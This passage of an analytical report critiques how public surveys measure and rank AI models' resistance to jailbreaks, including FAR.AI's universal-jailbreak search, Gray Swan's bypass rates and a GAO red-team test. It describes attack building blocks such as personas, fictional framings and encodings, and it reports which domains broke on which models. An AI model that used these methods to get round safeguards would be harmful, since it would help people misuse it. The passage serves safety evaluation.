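The left side is the log-odds of a bypass, so effects can add up without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. The average is $\mu$, and $a_f$, $b_v$ and $c_i$ are how far the family, the version and the request depart from it. The model treats each set of departures as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread. The more $a_f$ varies relative to $b_v$, the better you can predict an untested version's log-odds from its developer's name.

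NIST has recently promoted this approach for AI benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mixed model for it and applies it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, this often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. NIST notes that the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which testers can partly check. The paper also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the first but not on the second.

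*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a mixed model to jailbreak results, with separate effects for each prompt and each participant, so that a few easy prompts or skilled attackers don't determine the result of the comparison.

The simple equation assumes that each request has the same effect on every model, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. In Franco's survey, the models' weak points barely overlapped. For requests to write exploits, jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 but almost never on either Fable model, while persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. The equation therefore needs a term for each pairing of model and request, and estimating that term requires repeats.

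Low rates cause a second difficulty when each model has its own unrestricted effect. If a model has no observed bypasses, its best estimate is minus infinity on the log-odds scale, so the analysis has to use information from other models or from a prior. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a Bayesian study of attacks across languages and image inputs, uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. That may suit models with high bypass rates. But a bypass rate of 0.5% is −5.3 on the log-odds scale, and this prior puts less than 1% probability on rates that low or lower, so a survey of well-defended models would need a different prior.

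The hardest limit is the number of versions per developer. With one version each, the analysis can't separate $a_f$ from $b_v$. With three, the 95% interval for the spread between versions runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five groups at each level, but few developers have five current models that differ enough to count. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to weakly grouped yes-or-no data, the software could set the variation between groups to zero and return an ordinary analysis without warning. Testers with two or three versions per developer should publish a result for each named version and leave the family out of the ranking.

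## How current public surveys handle these choices

FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis all rank models by how well their safeguards hold up, but they use different measures. FAR.AI publishes the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, Gray Swan publishes a bypass rate per attempt, and Artificial Analysis publishes a score that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. FAR.AI's technical report gives enough detail to recalculate most of its figures, and one of the recalculated figures differs from the published one.

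### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in July 2026. It uses 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half ask for technical details with almost no innocent use, and two outside experts rated each of these requests. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. Including both kinds is a good answer to the complaint that blunt requests only test whether a model reacts to alarming words.

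Each attack combines building blocks from a set of 67, such as fictional settings, personas and text encodings, which allows more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on every model. None of them adapts to the target's replies, because FAR.AI judged that adaptive attacks would cost too much to run at this scale. It does acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

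Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests would take 540,000 probes per model, so FAR.AI used three stages and scored each domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to advance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54, which makes the attack universal |

The first stage uses 60,000 probes per model, and only attacks that pass it need more. This screening loses few good attacks. An attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works 30% of the time has a 19% chance of passing the first and then a 3% chance of passing the second. The last stage includes the 32 requests already used to test the attack, which biases the result slightly in the attack's favour.

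The table counts an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which FAR.AI also uses.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Interval | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
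| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

These counts support a ranking better than most published counts do. The gaps between 63 and 18 and between 18 and 0 are far too large to be due to chance, even after correcting for six pairwise comparisons. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied.

The expert column matters more to readers worried about skilled attackers. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal, so someone with that red-teamer's experience would need one or two attempts to build a universal attack. The expert's advantage came from choosing better building blocks, and it was largest where random search also did well.

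The test conditions differed slightly between models. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three, and it screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the others at high. More reasoning generally makes these models harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting put the two models that came out best at a disadvantage.

### How much the judge missed

FAR.AI's judge is GPT-5.4-mini, which scores each reply for compliance, relevance, and how many harmful points from a prepared list it contains. A reply has to pass all three tests. To check the judge, FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand.

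| Target | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Real bypasses missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | none to find |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | none to find |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

FAR.AI concludes that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. That is reasonable for Gemini and Grok, since the judge missed about the same share of bypasses on both. The labelled replies can't test the claim for the strongest models, because none of those models' replies contained a real bypass. Those replies also came from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the models that ended up with zero bypasses.

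FAR.AI had people re-read, blind, the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, and 18 labels changed. Blind re-reading is good practice, but doing it only for disagreements can only bring the labels closer to the judge's. For example, the first labellers marked five of GPT-5.5's replies as bypasses, the judge marked none of those five, and the second reading overturned all five labels.

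The true miss rate may well be higher than the table suggests. For Gemini and Grok, FAR.AI labelled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. Of the roughly 206 unflagged replies, 58 (28%) were real bypasses. Unflagged replies were probably much more common than flagged ones in the survey itself. If the judge flagged only a fifth of all replies, and 28% of the rest were bypasses as in the labelled sample, it missed more than half of the real bypasses.

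Missed bypasses matter more when a result depends on a threshold. At the judge's overall miss rate of 23.6%, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 real bypasses, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67%.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, and the judge may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, since the expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. A very effective attack may draw blunter replies that are easier to flag. The developers' filters are another likely cause. With no attack applied, they blocked 81% to 100% of the biological requests before the model wrote anything, depending on the model and the half of the request set.

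### How zero finds became $14,200

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This doesn't work for a model with none, so FAR.AI also calculates the cost to an imaginary attacker. The attacker takes attacks in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and drops those that work on fewer than half. Each survivor gets a full test of 103 tries, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. (The figure of 103 is the sample needed to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% error rate and 80% power. It exceeds the 72 requests in a domain, so this is a calculation and not something FAR.AI ran.)

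In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c\,\times\,\bigl[8 + 95\,\bar s\,\bigr]\times\frac{n}{W}\times R.$$

Here $c$ is the price of one try and $\bar s$ is the average chance that an attack passes the first test, so the bracket is the number of tries for a typical attack. The pool contains $n$ attacks. $W$ is roughly the number of universal attacks in the pool, with doubtful cases counting for less, and $R$ corrects for near-duplicates.

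With no finds, $W$ is zero and the cost is infinite, so FAR.AI replaces $W$ with $-\ln 0.05$, or 2.996, which is the rule of three. For 1,000 attacks, $n/W$ is then 334. This step is correct, since the exact one-sided bound for 0 of 1,000 is 0.299%, or one attack in 334.

The dollar figure is harder to accept because it is $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, including Grok 4.5 on biology, although the price of a try differs between models. Where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, the search was about 5 to 11 times as expensive for a second hypothetical attacker, who skips the quick test and gives every attack all 103 tries. The formula predicts this increase. It also predicts an increase of up to 13 times (103/8) where FAR.AI found none, but the figure there is $14,200 for both attackers.

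They can't both follow from the formula. In FAR.AI's own sensitivity analysis, the bound stays between $12,500 and $14,200 however the quick test changes. This suggests that the bound includes the cost of all 103 tries for almost every attack, even though hardly any attack on a well-defended model would get that far. If so, $14,200 is the bound for the wasteful attacker, and the careful attacker's bound could be as low as 8/103 of that, or about $1,100.

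This wouldn't change the order of the models. On the same measure, Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 to break and Gemini $307 to $581, in the domains where they broke. But FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" would no longer follow, because $1,100 is only about eleven times $102. The true gap could be far larger, since $1,100 is a lower bound. The hundredfold figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also mixes two measures, because it compares $58, an average of money actually spent, with a bound from the imaginary attacker.

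Even a correctly calculated bound would mean less than FAR.AI's wording suggests. FAR.AI is "95% confident" that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least" that sum. But the formula gives the average cost across attackers, so some would spend less. If one attack in 334 were universal, 5% of attackers would find one within 17 attacks, at about a twentieth of the average cost. Each of the twelve bounds also has its own 5% risk of error, so each would have to fall to about $7,800 for all twelve to hold together with 95% confidence. The bounds also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and tries random combinations of its building blocks.

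### Correcting for near-duplicate attacks

FAR.AI includes the factor $R$ because ten universal jailbreaks may be ten versions of one idea. It measures the similarity of two attacks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any block that every attack uses. It then calculates how many distinct attacks the successful ones amount to, much as a design effect reduces related probes to an equivalent number of independent ones.

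Suppose ten attacks succeed and each pair has a similarity of 0.5. They count as

$$\frac{10^2}{10 + 90\times 0.5} = 1.8$$

distinct attacks, so $R$ is 10/1.8, or 5.5, and the estimated cost rises by that factor. If the ten had nothing in common, $R$ would be 1.

For an attacker who picks at random, similar universal attacks are no harder to find than different ones, although FAR.AI argues that one large needle in a haystack is harder to find than many scattered ones. If 10 of 1,000 attacks are universal, the attacker finds the first after about 91 tries on average, however similar the ten are. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how exposed a model remains after a repair, because one patch might stop all ten attacks if they are versions of a single idea, but would leave nine working if they are all different.

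The choice of cost measure can reverse the results for individual domains. Cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain by money spent per jailbreak found, at $24. For the imaginary attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemical is the cheapest, at $102. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reached 75%. FAR.AI points out that both measures rank the four models in the same order, but a developer who wanted to repair the weakest domain first would start with cyber on one measure and chemical on the other.

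### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI also tested three predecessors. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or for their successors. In biology, the number of universal expert attacks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

FAR.AI describes the biological jailbreaks as eliminated. The same 500 attacks were run on both versions, so the comparison is paired, and ten changes in one direction with none in the other give a p-value of 0.002 if the ten are unrelated. But the red-teamer built all 500 around 23 core ideas, and if the ten came from two or three of them, the evidence is much weaker. The threshold can also exaggerate a change, since an attack whose success rate fell from 76% to 74% would disappear from the count. A real improvement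 in biology is still the most likely explanation, but "eliminated" applies only to these 500 attacks. The average success rate in biology for each version would be more informative than the count of universal attacks.

### Gray Swan's tracker

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Gray Swan tracker went public on 1 December 2026. The tracker gives bypass rates for chemical and biological misuse for 54 models, under both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan takes its attacks from its own public competitions and keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't check them for harmless or duplicated requests.

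The tracker's front page gives rates to a tenth of a percentage point, without confidence intervals or the number of attempts. A reader can still calculate how many attempts would be needed to distinguish two models' rates. The table does this, assuming independent attempts, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Comparison | Published rates | Attempts needed per model |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 1.4% and 5.7% | 290 |
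| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 1.4% and 2.3% | 3,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 2.9% and 3.3% | 29,400 |

The first gap is easy to establish, but the last would need far more attempts than most benchmarks make, and even more if they repeat the same requests or attacks. Readers should treat the two OpenAI models as tied on biological misuse until they see the counts.

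Gray Swan also ran the public competition of November 2026, in which 26 models faced 5.7 million attempts. The published ranking includes 24 of the models. The competition counts each message from a participant as an attempt, so someone who breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation has made ten attempts and one break, a rate of 10%. A test that counts each conversation as one attempt would score the same exchange as 100%. The competition's lowest rate, 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, therefore isn't comparable with rates from such a test.

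The number of attempts also makes the results look more precise than they are. If the attempts were independent, the overall rate of 2.8% would have a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. A model's rate therefore depends heavily on which of these people attacked it and how often they reused a working attack. Each model received about 219,000 attempts on average, though the front page doesn't show how evenly participants spread them. A realistic interval would require resampling participants instead of messages.

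An earlier competition, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AISI, had 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The fall to 2.8% could come from safer models, but the two events also had different models, tasks and participants, so the overall rates alone don't establish progress. Incentives may differ as well. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the relaunched competitions, while the 2025 event paid out $171,800.

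### Artificial Analysis and the two kinds of refusal

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December 2026. The index combines five tests, one of them adversarial. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

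The result also depends on how often a model answers harmless requests, so it doesn't rank models by jailbreak resistance alone. In an invented example where refusals get two thirds of the weight, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7. A model with 95% on both measures gets 95 and ranks higher, although it complies with harmful requests five times as often. For readers interested only in attacks, the adversarial component by itself is the relevant score.

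Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open ones locally without safety filters, on the grounds that a motivated attacker would do the same. An open model's score therefore doesn't apply to a hosted version of that model with filters.

The launch article also separates refusals at the API, where a filter stops the request, from refusals by the model itself. This is useful because nearly identical results can come from different safeguards. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests ten times without any attack. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol complied with one. But Claude's API blocked every request, while GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked about 3% of the technical chemical requests and left the rest to the model. A buyer who gets Claude through a service without the filter would therefore rely on the model's own refusals, which FAR.AI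 hardly tested.

### Other comparisons

In version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, safety scores for 39 text models fell by about 20 points on average under attack. This drop is the Resilience Gap discussed earlier. A ranking should use the score under attack rather than the gap.

The testing company PRISM Eval measures how many attempts an attack needs. In 2025 its automated attacker eventually got every type of harmful behaviour it tried from 37 of 41 models, so a best-of-K rate would have scored all 37 at 100%. But the average number of attempts varied more than 300-fold between models. This is a good reason to compare models by number of attempts rather than success rate when the attacker is strong. The counts come from a single attack tool, though, and another tool could change both the size of the gaps and the order of the models.

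In 2025, CAISI (now CAISSI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%. This very wide gap comes from a single technique. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the centre's first joint benchmark with Scale AI, which tests whether models recognise when a chemistry question could serve a harmful purpose. That is related to jailbreak resistance, but a model could recognise the danger and still comply when jailbroken.

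The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a different kind of test. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, report that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) names the four and reports that each produced its plan in under 12 hours. GAO's own summary identifies them only by letter. GAO randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. Like other open-ended red teaming, this test gives no basis for ranking the platforms.

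| Survey | Headline figure | Attacks | Missing or easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | 1,500 fixed combinations, the same for every model | FAR.AI redacts the working attacks. One bound covers every zero |
| Gray Swan benchmarks | Breaks per attempt | Single-turn and multi-turn | Test items are private. The front page gives no intervals or attempt counts |
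| Gray Swan competition | Breaks per message | Whatever participants try | The front page gives no attempts per model |
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted average of refusing and answering | Common techniques, in a purpose-built component | Open models run without filters |
| AILuminate Jailbreak | Safety score lost under attack | Standard suite | A small loss can go with a poor score |
| PRISM Eval | Average attempts to success | Automated and adaptive | The figure depends on the attacking tool |
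| CAISI on DeepSeek | Share of malicious requests answered | One common technique | Other techniques may give other gaps |
| GAO | One attack plan per platform | Investigators, up to 12 hours | The summary doesn't link results to named platforms |

### When two surveys cover the same model

FAR.AI and Franco both tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and their results seem to conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either model. Franco's TAP and PAP attacks together succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5.

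Most of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. An attack that works on 5% of requests adds to Franco's rate but fails FAR.AI's first stage almost every time. TAP also adapts to the target's replies, and FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks. Franco's requests cover 55 subcategories of harm, including psychological manipulation, while FAR.AI's concern weapons and hacking, where Anthropic's filters are strictest. The two surveys agree on fixed disguises, the part of Franco's survey closest to FAR.AI's method. In Franco's tests, these worked in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

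GAO's investigators broke both Claude and ChatGPT a few months before FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either developer's models, but the two tests measured different things. GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each platform and had hours to get it, whereas FAR.AI tested whether one fixed attack would work on three quarters of a domain. GAO also tested in the spring, probably on earlier versions, and used the public platforms rather than the API. AISI reports universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which is harder to reconcile with FAR.AI's zeros through differences in definition alone. The most likely explanation is effort, since specialists who develop an attack against one target can find jailbreaks that 1,500 ready-made combinations miss.

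Surveys that test different model versions can still be compared loosely by developer. Conley and Chang tested older models for Cisco and found the same single-turn order as FAR.AI: Claude and GPT resisted attacks much better than Gemini, and Gemini did better than Grok. In multi-turn conversations, Claude and GPT stayed ahead, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. Claude and GPT therefore lead Gemini and Grok across two surveys and two attack formats, while the order of Gemini and Grok depends on the format.
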